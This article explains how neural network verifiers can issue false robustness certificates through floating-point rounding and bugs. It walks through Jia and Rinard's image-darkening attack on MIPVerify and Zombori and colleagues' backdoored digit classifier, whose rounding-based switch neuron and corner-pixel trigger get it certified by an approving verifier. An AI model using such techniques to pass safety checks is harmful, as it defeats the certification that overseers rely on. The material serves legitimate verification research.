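# When neural network verifiers are wrong: rounding error, software bugs and the worth of a safety certificate

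## What a neural network verifier claims, and how computers round numbers

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot establish this, because almost any region of interest contains too many inputs to run. One of the first serious applications was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out that one of these networks might give a dangerous advisory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a verifier they used to prove, among other things, that the 42 networks concerned never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly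 ahead.

A verifier's positive answer is a certificate that the property holds for every input in the region. Anyone who relies on a certificate has to trust the verifier rather than the network's behaviour on untested inputs. Verifiers have issued certificates for properties that do not hold, because computers round numbers and programs have bugs.

### ReLU networks and the robustness question

The networks that most verifiers handle consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). On any set of inputs where no neuron's sum changes sign, a ReLU network is a single linear function,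 which is easy to reason about. But a network with n ReLUs, each either on or off, can have up to 2^n of these linear pieces.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, explain their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose sum is s. The two hidden neurons compute p = max(s, 0) and q = max(−s, 0), and the output is y = −p − q. For the input (1, 0.5), s = 1.5, so p = 1.5, q = 0 and y = −1.5. The property to prove is that y > −5 for every input in the region where both coordinates are between −2 and 2. This is true because at least one of p and q is always zero, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|, whose lowest value on the region is −4, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). A verifier needs a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of neurons, where no such shortcut exists.

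Researchers most often verify a property called local robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Given a reference input, such as a photograph, and a radius ε, the network is locally robust at that input if no input within distance ε changes the classification. Distance usually means the largest change to any single input value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. Local robustness matters because people can often fool an ordinarily trained classifier with changes too small to see.

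The margin is the score of the reference class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust exactly when the margin is positive everywhere in the region. The toy network is an example of this if we treat y + 5 as the margin, (0, 0) as the reference input and 2 as the radius.

A verifier can certify the property, return a counterexample (an input that lies in the region and violates the property), or return "unknown", often because it ran out of time. Papers with roots in logic describe the verifier as searching for a violation, so "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that it certified the property and "satisfiable" (SAT) means that it found a counterexample.

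Soundness and completeness describe how far a verifier's answers can be trusted. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines them in the usual way. A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample for a while and issues a certificate whenever it finds none is complete, but its certificates don't prove that the properties are true.

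Complete verification can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. A complete verifier with a time limit leaves some questions unanswered, as an incomplete one does, but the user knows which ones. A failure of soundness is worse because the user gets a wrong answer and sees no sign that it is wrong.

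### Three families of verifier

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, layer by layer, starting from the limits on the inputs. In the toy network s lies between −4 and 4, so p and q each lie between 0 and 4, and y = −p − q lies between −8 and 0. A lower limit of −8 does not exclude y ≤ −5, so the verifier must return "unknown" for a true property. The arithmetic is correct, but the limits omit the fact that p and q cannot both be 4 at once. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which recovers much of this information by limiting each neuron with linear functions as well as plain numbers. DeepPoly, from *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), uses the same idea. It stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron, then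 substitutes the expressions backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). To get a lower limit, it substitutes the lower expression where a weight is positive and the upper expression where the weight is negative.

The toy network shows the gain. For s between −4 and 4, the ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−4, 0) to (4, 4), so p ≤ s/2 + 2, and by the same argument q ≤ −s/2 + 2. Both neurons enter y with weight −1, so the upper expressions go in:

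y ≥ −(s/2 + 2) − (−s/2 + 2) = −4.

The s cancels, and the property follows. Usually, though, the linear limits leave some slack, which grows through the layers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that when approximate methods fail, we do not know whether the property holds. Their advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues computed a certified robustness radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

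A second family states the network exactly, as a set of constraints, and hands these to a solver. The weighted sums are linear and need no special treatment. For the ReLU, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the paper behind the verifier MIPVerify, add a switch d that can only be 0 or 1. Let h = max(z, 0), and suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The constraints are

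h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. With d = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Optimisation with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), and commercial solvers for it are very good. On the toy network, the solver would minimise y and find −4, which settles the question. Only neurons whose sum can take either sign within the region need a switch, so MIPVerify first runs bound propagation to identify them and to obtain l and u. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of these "unstable" neurons, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1,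 they report counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest.

Logic solvers take much the same constraints, written as a formula. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classical procedure for linear constraints. It lets ReLU constraints be violated temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron repeatedly (five times in the ACAS Xu experiments). Splitting on every neuron from the start would give up to 2^300 cases for one ACAS Xu network.

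Branch and bound, the third family, starts from bounds that are quick to compute and divides the problem wherever they are too loose. Plain intervals failed on the toy network, but splitting its input region on the sign of s works. If s ≥ 0, then q = 0 and p is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. If s ≤ 0, the same holds with p and q exchanged. Both halves satisfy y > −5, so the whole region does. In a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open parts. It drops each part whose lower bound is above the threshold and splits the others again, either by dividing the input region or by fixing a neuron as on or off. It stops early if it finds a counterexample. Once every ReLU in a part has a fixed state, that part is an ordinary linear problem, so the search always ends, though it may take impractically long.

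The families overlap a good deal. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other exact methods are special cases of branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025, computes CROWN-style bounds on a graphics processor inside a branch-and-bound search, and adds a MILP solver for smaller networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

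### Floating-point numbers

The reasoning so far concerns real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a string of binary digits called the significand, and a power of two that scales it. The 32-bit format stores 23 binary digits of the significand and the 64-bit format stores 52. The leading digit of a normal number's significand is always 1 and is not stored, so the precision is 24 and 53 binary digits respectively.

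The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. Up to 2^24 (16,777,216), every whole number has an exact 32-bit form, but between 2^24 and 2^25 only even numbers do. After each operation, the hardware rounds the exact result to a number it can represent, normally the nearest. The largest relative error of one rounding is called the unit roundoff, which is about 6 × 10^-8 (2^-24) in 32-bit arithmetic and about 1.1 × 10^-16 (2^-53) in 64-bit arithmetic.

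In 32-bit arithmetic, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 is 16,777,217, which is halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216, or 2^24. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer for this sum, but it fails in the same way on 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. Szász and colleagues use both sums to show how precision and the order of operations can change a result.

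The addition erred by about one part in 17 million, which is within the unit roundoff, and the subtraction was exact. But the addition's error was small only relative to 2^24, which the subtraction then cancelled. Floating-point arithmetic guarantees that each operation's error is small relative to its own result, but this guarantee does not extend to the final result of a calculation in which large numbers cancel.

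The order of operations also matters. Computed as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the 64-bit sum gives 1, the correct value. So floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A neuron may add up thousands of products, and in exact arithmetic their order doesn't matter. But software libraries choose an order that is fast on the hardware, often splitting the sum among parallel processors, and Szász and colleagues point out that the order, and with it the result, can vary from one run to the next.

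Rounding does no harm in most calculations. When the toy network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, only the addition x₁ + x₂ rounds, and since that sum is at most 4 in size, the computed y is off by at most 4 × 2^-24, about 2.4 × 10^-7. The property y > −5 holds with a margin of 1, so this error cannot make it fail. Rounding becomes a threat when the margin is about as small as the accumulated error, or when the network contains large intermediate values that cancel. An ordinary network can come close to the first situation by chance, and anyone who chooses the weights can easily arrange the second.

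### Where a false certificate comes from

The first source of error is rounding inside the verifier. General-purpose logic solvers typically calculate with exact fractions. But *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that the logic-based verifiers for neural networks all use inexact floating-point arithmetic for efficiency, and that MILP solvers typically do the same. Katz and colleagues explained that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and that a large network can require millions of steps that each multiply and divide. Their verifier, Reluplex, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded 10^-6. They wrote that this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

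In the exact encoding, a wrong limit can produce a false certificate. Suppose an error sets the lower limit l to −3 instead of −4 for both hidden neurons of the toy network. At the input (−2, −2), the sum s is −4. The constraints then require p ≥ 0 together with p ≤ −1 if d = 0, or p ≤ −4 if d = 1. No value of p satisfies them, so the solver excludes (−2, −2). It also excludes (2, 2) because of the constraints for q. The solver would report a minimum of −3, and the verifier would certify y > −3.5, which is false. Rounding errors in so small a network are far smaller than one unit, but a tiny error removes a tiny strip of inputs in the same way. Some verifiers guard against this with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists DeepPoly among the methods designed to stay sound under floating-point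 arithmetic.

Rounding inside the deployed network is a separate problem. The proof concerns the real-valued network, while the deployed program computes a slightly different function that depends on its precision and order of operations. Szász and colleagues stress that even a verifier working in perfect arithmetic would prove a theorem about the real-valued network rather than the deployed one. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one.

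The last source of error is software bugs. Verifiers are large programs, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, write that they are known to be as prone to errors as any other software. In the toy network, backward substitution has to use a neuron's upper limit wherever its weight is negative. A programmer who mistakenly used the lower limits, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, would get y ≥ 0 and a certificate for y > −1, although y is −4 at (2, 2). Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, write that verifying the verifier itself is typically infeasible for tools this complex. Jia and Rinard mention that earlier large benchmarks had already revealed occasional mistakes by both Reluplex and MIPVerify.

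### Checking a counterexample and checking a certificate

These errors can produce false counterexamples as well as false certificates, but false counterexamples are much less worrying because they are easy to check. If a verifier reports that y > −5 fails at (2, 2), anyone can confirm that (2, 2) lies in the region, run the network on it, get −4 and dismiss the report. For a real network, the check takes one evaluation, a fraction of a second, and requires no understanding of how the verifier works. The 2025 competition used this check when tools disagreed. The burden of proof fell on the tool that reported a violation, and the organisers ran its input through onnxruntime, a standard library for executing networks, ignoring any output value the tool supplied. The check is also subject to rounding, so two machines may give different verdicts on an input right at the boundary, but it tests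 the network as some computer actually runs it.

A certificate comes with no such input. It means that no violation exists anywhere in the region, and no single run of the network can show this. Running the network on many inputs can refute a certificate but cannot confirm it, and running every input is impractical even for the toy network. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers between −2 and 2, hence about 4.6 × 10^18 input pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 146 years. Exhaustive testing would take far longer for a network that reads small images of handwritten digits, which has 784 inputs instead of two.

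Few verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check. Without one, the user of a certificate has to trust the verifier, and a false certificate can go unnoticed until someone finds an input that violates the certified property. Random sampling is unlikely to find such an input if the violations fill only a thin strip at the edge of the region, so anyone trying to expose a false certificate needs some idea of where to search.

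## Images that break a certificate of robustness

A natural way to find a false certificate is to search around a reference image that the verifier only just certifies. Jia and Rinard presented an attack based on this idea at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021. They trained two image classifiers with a published method and did not alter the weights, so the attacker chooses only the images. For each of several common ways of running the network, they tried to refute a certificate by finding a reference image that MIPVerify certifies at a given radius and a second image within that radius that the deployed network puts in a different class.

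### Rounding noise in the scores

In exact arithmetic, a small enough change to one pixel does not switch any neuron on or off, so each score moves in proportion to that change. In a deployed network, the altered pixel enters many products and sums, any of which may now round differently. Jia and Rinard observed that the scores therefore fluctuate irregularly, and that a tiny change to the input can shift them disproportionately. Each shift is small, but an attacker can try thousands of tiny changes and keep the ones that help.

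The noise also depends on the software. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and adds up the products of weights and pixel values at each position. Libraries compute these sums in different ways. Jia and Rinard compared five, using the machine-learning library PyTorch and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines for its graphics processors. Two write the convolution as a matrix multiplication, one on an ordinary processor and one on a graphics processor. Two are the default convolution routines on the same two kinds of hardware, and the fifth is Winograd's method on a graphics processor. All five would give the same scores in exact arithmetic, but in practice their scores fluctuate differently as the image changes, so a network may misclassify an image with one routine and get it right with the other four.

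Winograd's method saves multiplications, and a small case shows what it costs in accuracy. Take a filter with weights g₀, g₁, g₂ sliding over four inputs d₀ to d₃. The two outputs are

r₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ and r₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂,

which take six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four, because the sums of filter weights need computing only once:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀, m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2,
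m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2, m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂,
r₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃, r₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄.

The output r₀ does not include the product d₂g₀. The method subtracts this product in m₁ and adds it back through m₂ and m₃, but in rounded arithmetic the subtraction and addition may not cancel exactly. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) shows that the bound on the worst-case error grows exponentially with the size of the convolution.

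### Why borderline images exist

Rounding noise can overturn a certificate only if the margin somewhere in the region is as small as the noise. The worst-case margin f(x) of an image x is the smallest margin anywhere within the radius around it, and the network is robust at x exactly when f(x) is positive. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust at some image of class t and does not assign every image to class t, then for any positive number E, however small, there is an image x with 0 < f(x) < E.

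To prove this, let x⁺ be the image at which the network is robust, so f(x⁺) > 0, and let x⁻ be an image that the network puts in another class. The margin for class t is negative at x⁻, and x⁻ lies in its own region, so f(x⁻) is negative too. Along the straight line from x⁺ to x⁻, the scores and the region change continuously, so f does too. It therefore takes every value between f(x⁺) and f(x⁻), including values between 0 and E.

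ReLU networks are continuous, so the result covers every network in the experiments, and no training method can remove borderline images without making the classifier useless. But the result does not guarantee a false certificate at any of these images. The proposition is about exact numbers, and stored images have limited precision. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so an attacker cannot bring f arbitrarily close to zero. A false certificate requires f to be close enough to zero and the noise to push the margin in the right direction, and experiments are needed to show whether both happen in practice.

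### From a test image to a counterexample

The attack starts from a test image that MIPVerify certifies and darkens it by multiplying every pixel by a factor α, which ranges from 1 (unchanged) to 0 (black). The network gives the black image a single class, so for an image of any other class f must reach zero somewhere on the way to black. The attack finds that point by repeatedly running the verifier at the midpoint of the remaining interval of α and keeping the half in which the verdict changes. Twenty calls determine α to within about a millionth. The resulting image may be slightly or much darker than the original, and MIPVerify only just certifies it. Jia and Rinard call such an image quasi-safe.

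Next the attack looks for the image with the smallest margin in the region around the darkened one. MIPVerify's MILP solver can already do this search. The image it returns should have a margin barely above zero.

The program then searches randomly around that worst image, using only the deployed network. It adds random noise, on the scale of rounding error, to one small patch of the image at a time. The patches are four pixels square, or five for the Winograd routine. The program resets any pixel outside the permitted region, runs the network and keeps the change only if the margin fell. It sweeps the whole image many times. Noise this faint hardly changes the real-valued network's margin, but it samples many different patterns of rounding. The search succeeds if the accumulated changes push the computed margin below zero.

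### 82 false certificates in 320 attempts

Jia and Rinard ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, on two networks, one for MNIST (handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 output channels, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The training method encourages neurons to stay on or stay off throughout the region of allowed perturbations, so the solver has fewer on/off cases to consider. The MNIST network is provably robust on 94.63% of test images at a radius of 0.1. The CIFAR10 network is provably robust on 44.73% at a radius of 2/255, or two brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

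Halving keeps the number of verifier calls low, but each call is slow, so they drew only 32 certified test images at random from each set. Running each network in five ways gave 320 cases, and the search found a counterexample in 82.

| How the network computes its convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) | Both (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 | 18 |
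| Default routine, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Default routine (cuDNN), graphics processor | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Winograd's method (cuDNN), graphics processor | 7 | 25 | 32 |

Winograd's method failed in half of its cases, as expected from its larger rounding errors. But every routine failed on at least one image in each set, and the search succeeded against all five on some images.

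The margins at the start of the random search explain much of the pattern. In 18 cases no search was needed, because the deployed network already misclassified the image that the solver had returned. The search also succeeded in all 17 cases where the starting margin was positive but below 8.3 × 10^-7. The other 47 successes started from larger margins, up to 3.2 × 10^-4. That is more than 5,000 times the unit roundoff of 32-bit arithmetic, so the margins at risk extend well beyond a few units in the last decimal place.

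The 238 failures mostly reflect the solver's limits. Jia and Rinard attribute them to large margins at the start of the search, up to 3.7, and rounding error cannot close a gap of that size. They say the margins were large because the verifier sometimes ran out of time before finding the worst image, and sometimes used different arithmetic from the deployed network, so that the worst image for one was not the worst for the other. A longer time limit might well have produced more successes, so 82 is best read as a lower bound for these images.

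These cases show that MIPVerify's certificates are not sound in practice. The experiment does not show whether the real-valued network is robust at the darkened images, because rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network plays a part and it does not separate the two. Either way, someone relying on the certificate gets the wrong answer. Jia published the code, trained weights, attack logs and images in *realadv*, so others can check the pairs without repeating the slow part.

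### A verifier with slack, and a network that removes it

MIPVerify is vulnerable to rounding error because it is a complete verifier and calculates the worst-case margin almost exactly. CROWN's linear bounds usually underestimate that margin, so it should refuse to certify images that are only just robust. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on the 32 MNIST test images and their darkened versions. It certified 29 of the test images but none of the darkened ones, all of which MIPVerify had certified. On an ordinary network, then, CROWN's loose bounds happen to protect it from rounding error.

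An attacker who can design the network can remove that margin. Jia and Rinard built a small network to do this. It takes a single-channel image of 13 × 13 pixels and outputs two scores. One is the output of a single ReLU neuron u, and the other is the constant 10^-7. The weights are random. The biases keep every neuron before u active throughout the region around a chosen image, and they make the maximum of u's weighted sum over that region exactly zero. So u should output zero everywhere in the region, and the constant should win by 10^-7.

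CROWN certifies this, and the certificate is correct in exact arithmetic. No neuron before u changes state, so the network up to that point is a single linear function on the region, and CROWN's linear bounds on it are exact. Linearity also means that the weighted sum is greatest at the corner of the region where each pixel moves by the full radius in the direction given by the sign of its overall weight. Starting from that corner, the random search found images for which the computed value of u exceeded the constant in all five implementations. It needed more sweeps than before because the small image has fewer patches to alter.

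This network also shows another way for the verifier's calculation to part from the deployed one. A layer whose neurons are all on does nothing but multiply and add, so verifiers commonly merge it into the next layer to save time:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The two sides are equal for real numbers but can differ in rounded arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, the weights are 0.777 and 2.22, and the input is 1.55. The deployed network works layer by layer, so it computes 0.777 × 1.55 = 1.20435, rounds this to 1.20, multiplies by 2.22 to get 2.664, and rounds that to 2.66. The verifier first multiplies the weights to get 1.72494, which it rounds to 1.72. It then computes 1.72 × 1.55 = 2.666, which rounds to 2.67. With 24 binary digits the discrepancy is far smaller, but the margin in this network is only 10^-7.

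A margin of 10^-7 would look odd to anyone who printed the scores. Jia and Rinard note that the designer can hide it by multiplying both scores by 10^7 and limiting the results to between −2 and 2. The certified scores are then 0 and 1, which look normal. If rounding raises u to 3 × 10^-7, the scores become 2 and 1 and the classification flips. The designer can also hide the factor of 10^7 by using seven layers that each multiply by 10.

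### Would a safety margin fix it?

Jia and Rinard reject two defences that try to avoid the boundary where the attack works. One is to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, and the other is to accept a certificate only if the worst-case margin exceeds some threshold. They argue that no existing complete verifier based on floating-point arithmetic came with any guarantee, so the true robust radius could fall short of the claimed one by much more than a small safety margin allows for. They mention that MIPVerify had returned "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined operation, on networks from which researchers had pruned neurons or connections, a failure that claiming a slightly smaller radius would not fix.

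A threshold on the margin would probably have worked in the main experiment, where nobody had tampered with the networks. The largest gap that the search crossed was 3.2 × 10^-4, so demanding a certified margin of 0.001 should have stopped it on both networks. The proposed cut in the radius is less convincing. Reducing the radius by 10^-5 raises the worst-case margin by roughly 10^-5 times the sum of the margin's slopes over all pixels. If the slopes add up to 10, say, the margin rises by only 10^-4, which is less than the largest gap the search crossed. A larger cut would work better, but how large it needs to be depends on the network.

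A fixed threshold on the scores fails against a hostile designer. In the disguised network the certified margin is 1 and the certificate is still false. Rescaling the scores does not defeat a cut in the certified radius, but a designer can enlarge the rounding error instead. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, demonstrates this on a certifier whose certificates are conservative because it overestimates how fast the margin can change with the input. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy on test images hardly changed (98.33% against 98.40%), but the gap between the deployed and the real-valued network grew by about six orders of magnitude. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3 (the Euclidean distance,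 not the largest change to a pixel). For 24 of them, a search found another image within that distance that the network put in a different class.

A safety margin is the right idea, but it has to come from a proven bound on the rounding error of the particular network and the software that runs it. A verifier that works with real numbers doesn't provide such a bound. Jia and Rinard reach a similar conclusion. They call for error bounds that hold for both the verifier and the deployed implementation, which they consider extremely challenging, and they outline approaches using conservative solvers and networks restricted to a coarse grid of values.

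### Ordinary images

None of the 82 counterexamples uses an unmodified test image. Each required darkening an image by a factor found through many queries to the verifier. The counterexamples don't show whether images that nobody has tuned ever fall in the range where the verifier can be wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that certified images seldom have margins small enough for this to happen. If their worst-case margins were spread evenly over a range of 10 units, about one image in 31,000 would fall within 3.2 × 10^-4 of zero, the largest gap in the experiment. Real margins won't be evenly spread, but the order of magnitude explains why a test set of 10,000 images might contain no example. In the experiment, 29 of the 32 MNIST test images passed the looser CROWN, which also suggests that most of them had plenty of margin.

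Murray tested three naturally trained networks, for MNIST, CIFAR10 and pictures of clothing. For every test image that the certifier accepted at the usual distance, he looked for another image within that distance, with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, that the network classified differently. He found none, though the search was not exhaustive. False certificates did exist for the same networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, which are far too small to be of interest. For rounding error to produce a false certificate from Murray's certifier, it has to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which the check is conservative. A complete verifier such as MIPVerify is not conservative, so only the first amount protects its certificates.

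Tests of plain classification, without certificates, gave similar results. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for several runtime programs that execute networks on servers or phones. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the original class for every input (7,854 images for the image classifiers), although individual scores differed by up to 4.5 × 10^-3. This is limited evidence about certificates, because the tests checked only individual images, while a certificate covers the worst image in a whole region, where the margin is smaller. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, show that changing the processor can change the class when the margin is tiny. A picture that two Intel processors classified as a shirt,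 with confidence 0.50000011, became a coat on an AMD processor, with confidence 0.49999996. When the confidence was near 0.987, the same change of processor altered only the eighth decimal place.

All this holds only as long as nobody is choosing the images. An outsider who can submit the reference image can make borderline cases as common as they like. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) craft images with little visible distortion whose predicted label reveals which kind of machine ran the network. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes later work on "Chimera examples", inputs that a network may classify as a cat with Intel's mathematics library and as a dog with NVIDIA's. Neither attack involves a verifier, but like the darkened digits, both work because a long enough search can bring an image so close to a decision boundary that rounding error matters.

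## A backdoored network that a complete verifier passed

Jia and Rinard's main attack left the networks unchanged and searched for images on which MIPVerify was wrong. An attacker who builds the network has an easier task. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (ICLR 2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input, into a classifier of handwritten digits. MIPVerify gave the same results for the altered classifier as for the original, although the backdoor could change the classification of every test image. The researchers had official approval schemes in mind. If an authority one day uses a verifier to decide which AI systems are safe, a supplier could submit such a network and have it approved.

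### A neuron that should output 1

The attack depends on one neuron that computes w − w + 1, where w is a very large number. The exact answer is always 1. In rounded arithmetic, the 1 can vanish, as it can in 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, unless the computer adds it last.

If w is 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16, then (w + 1) − w evaluates to 0 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Neighbouring numbers just above 2^54 are 4 apart, so w + 1 rounds to w. Computing 1 − w first and then adding w also gives 0. Just below 2^54 the spacing is 2, so 2^54 − 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it to 2^54.

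At w = 2^53, only the first of these two orders fails, because 64-bit floating point can represent 2^53 − 1 exactly. This is probably why Zombori and colleagues say an error is possible once w exceeds 2^53 but use values from 2^54 upwards in their experiments.

An error of 1 is tiny compared with w, but it is the neuron's entire output. Zombori and colleagues built a small network in which that output decides the class. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and with one choice of weights it computes

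A = max(x − 0.5, 0)
B = max(1 − 3A, 0)
C = max(wB − w + 1, 0)

The score of the first class is C, and the score of the second is max(1 − 2C, 0). If x is at most 0.5, then A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the first class wins. If x is even slightly above 0.5, B falls below 1. That small shortfall multiplied by w exceeds 1, so C = 0 and the second class wins. The transition between the two cases is so narrow that no 64-bit value of x falls inside it.

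A verifier that drops the 1 analyses a different network, in which C = max(wB − w, 0). Because B never exceeds 1, C is 0 for every input. The second class then appears to win everywhere, and the analysis misses half of the input range.

### Three solvers, one wrong answer

Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether any valid input within distance 1 of x = 0.75 gets a different class. The correct answer is yes, because that region covers the whole input range and any x up to 0.5 is a counterexample. They tried 500 random values for the slope of B (−3 in the formulas above), each combined with every power of two from 2^54 to 2^70 for w. They ran all 8,500 settings with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, and none of the solvers found a counterexample in any setting.

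Three independently written solvers failed in the same way, so the cause is unlikely to be a bug in one of them. A MILP solver rearranges and combines constraints instead of adding a neuron's inputs in a fixed order. It uses many heuristics, which the vendors of commercial solvers usually keep secret, so the user cannot make it add the 1 last. Before the main search, MIPVerify also tightens each neuron's limits, first with interval arithmetic, then with a simplified linear problem and finally with a shortened run of the full solver. If this step finds that a neuron's sum is never positive, it replaces the neuron's output with a constant zero. An error here would remove C from the problem, though Zombori and colleagues don't trace where the 1 disappears.

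They assume that the deployed network adds the bias, here the 1, last. The deployed network and the real-valued network then both compute C = 1 when x is at most 0.5, and only the verifier is wrong. Jia and Rinard's experiment left open whether the certificates also failed for the real-valued network. Here MIPVerify's certificate does fail for that network, so the verifier is not even theoretically sound.

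If the deployed network added its terms in an order that also lost the 1, C would stay at zero, the hidden behaviour would never appear, and the certificate would happen to be true in practice. Zombori and colleagues argue that the attacker can avoid this, because whoever supplies the network often controls how it runs, while the verifier checks only its structure and weights. They also conjecture that an attacker could exploit any other fixed order of addition in a similar way.

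### A switch instead of a drift

With the darkened images, rounding moved the scores only slightly, across a nearby boundary, but in the small network above it changes them from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. Zombori and colleagues call this "a switch with two very distinct positions", and the rounding error determines which position the verifier computes.

For this reason, the safety margins from the last section do not help. Requiring a certified margin of 0.001, or even 0.5, would not stop the verifier from certifying the small network, because it calculates a margin of 1 for the wrong function. Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed does not help either, because the inputs that violate the property are not confined to the edge of the region.

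Weights as large as 10^17 would look strange to anyone who inspected the network, but Zombori and colleagues show that a designer can disguise them and still make MIPVerify give the wrong answer nearly every time.

### The digit classifier

A more realistic test used the MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had verified at a radius of 0.1. The backdoor's trigger is the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. The backdoor activates when that pixel exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

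The altered network computes the ten digit scores as before and makes a second copy with every score shifted by one class. A version of the switch neuron then sets one copy to zero. When the corner pixel is 0, the switch zeroes the shifted copy and the network behaves like the original. When the pixel is above 0.05, the switch zeroes the original copy instead, so the network classifies a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. The class shift was an arbitrary choice, and the same switch could trigger any other behaviour.

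Adversarial error is the share of test images for which some image within the radius gets the wrong class. At a radius of 0.1, the altered network's true adversarial error is 100%. The corner pixel of any image can be raised to 0.1, which is enough to activate the backdoor, and an active backdoor always changes the original network's answer. MIPVerify, running with Gurobi, reported 4.38%, the same figure that Tjeng and colleagues had published for the network without a backdoor. In the verifier's model the backdoor is always off, so MIPVerify was in effect analysing the old network. It falsely certified about 9,560 of the 10,000 test images. These images were not specially searched for, and none were borderline cases.

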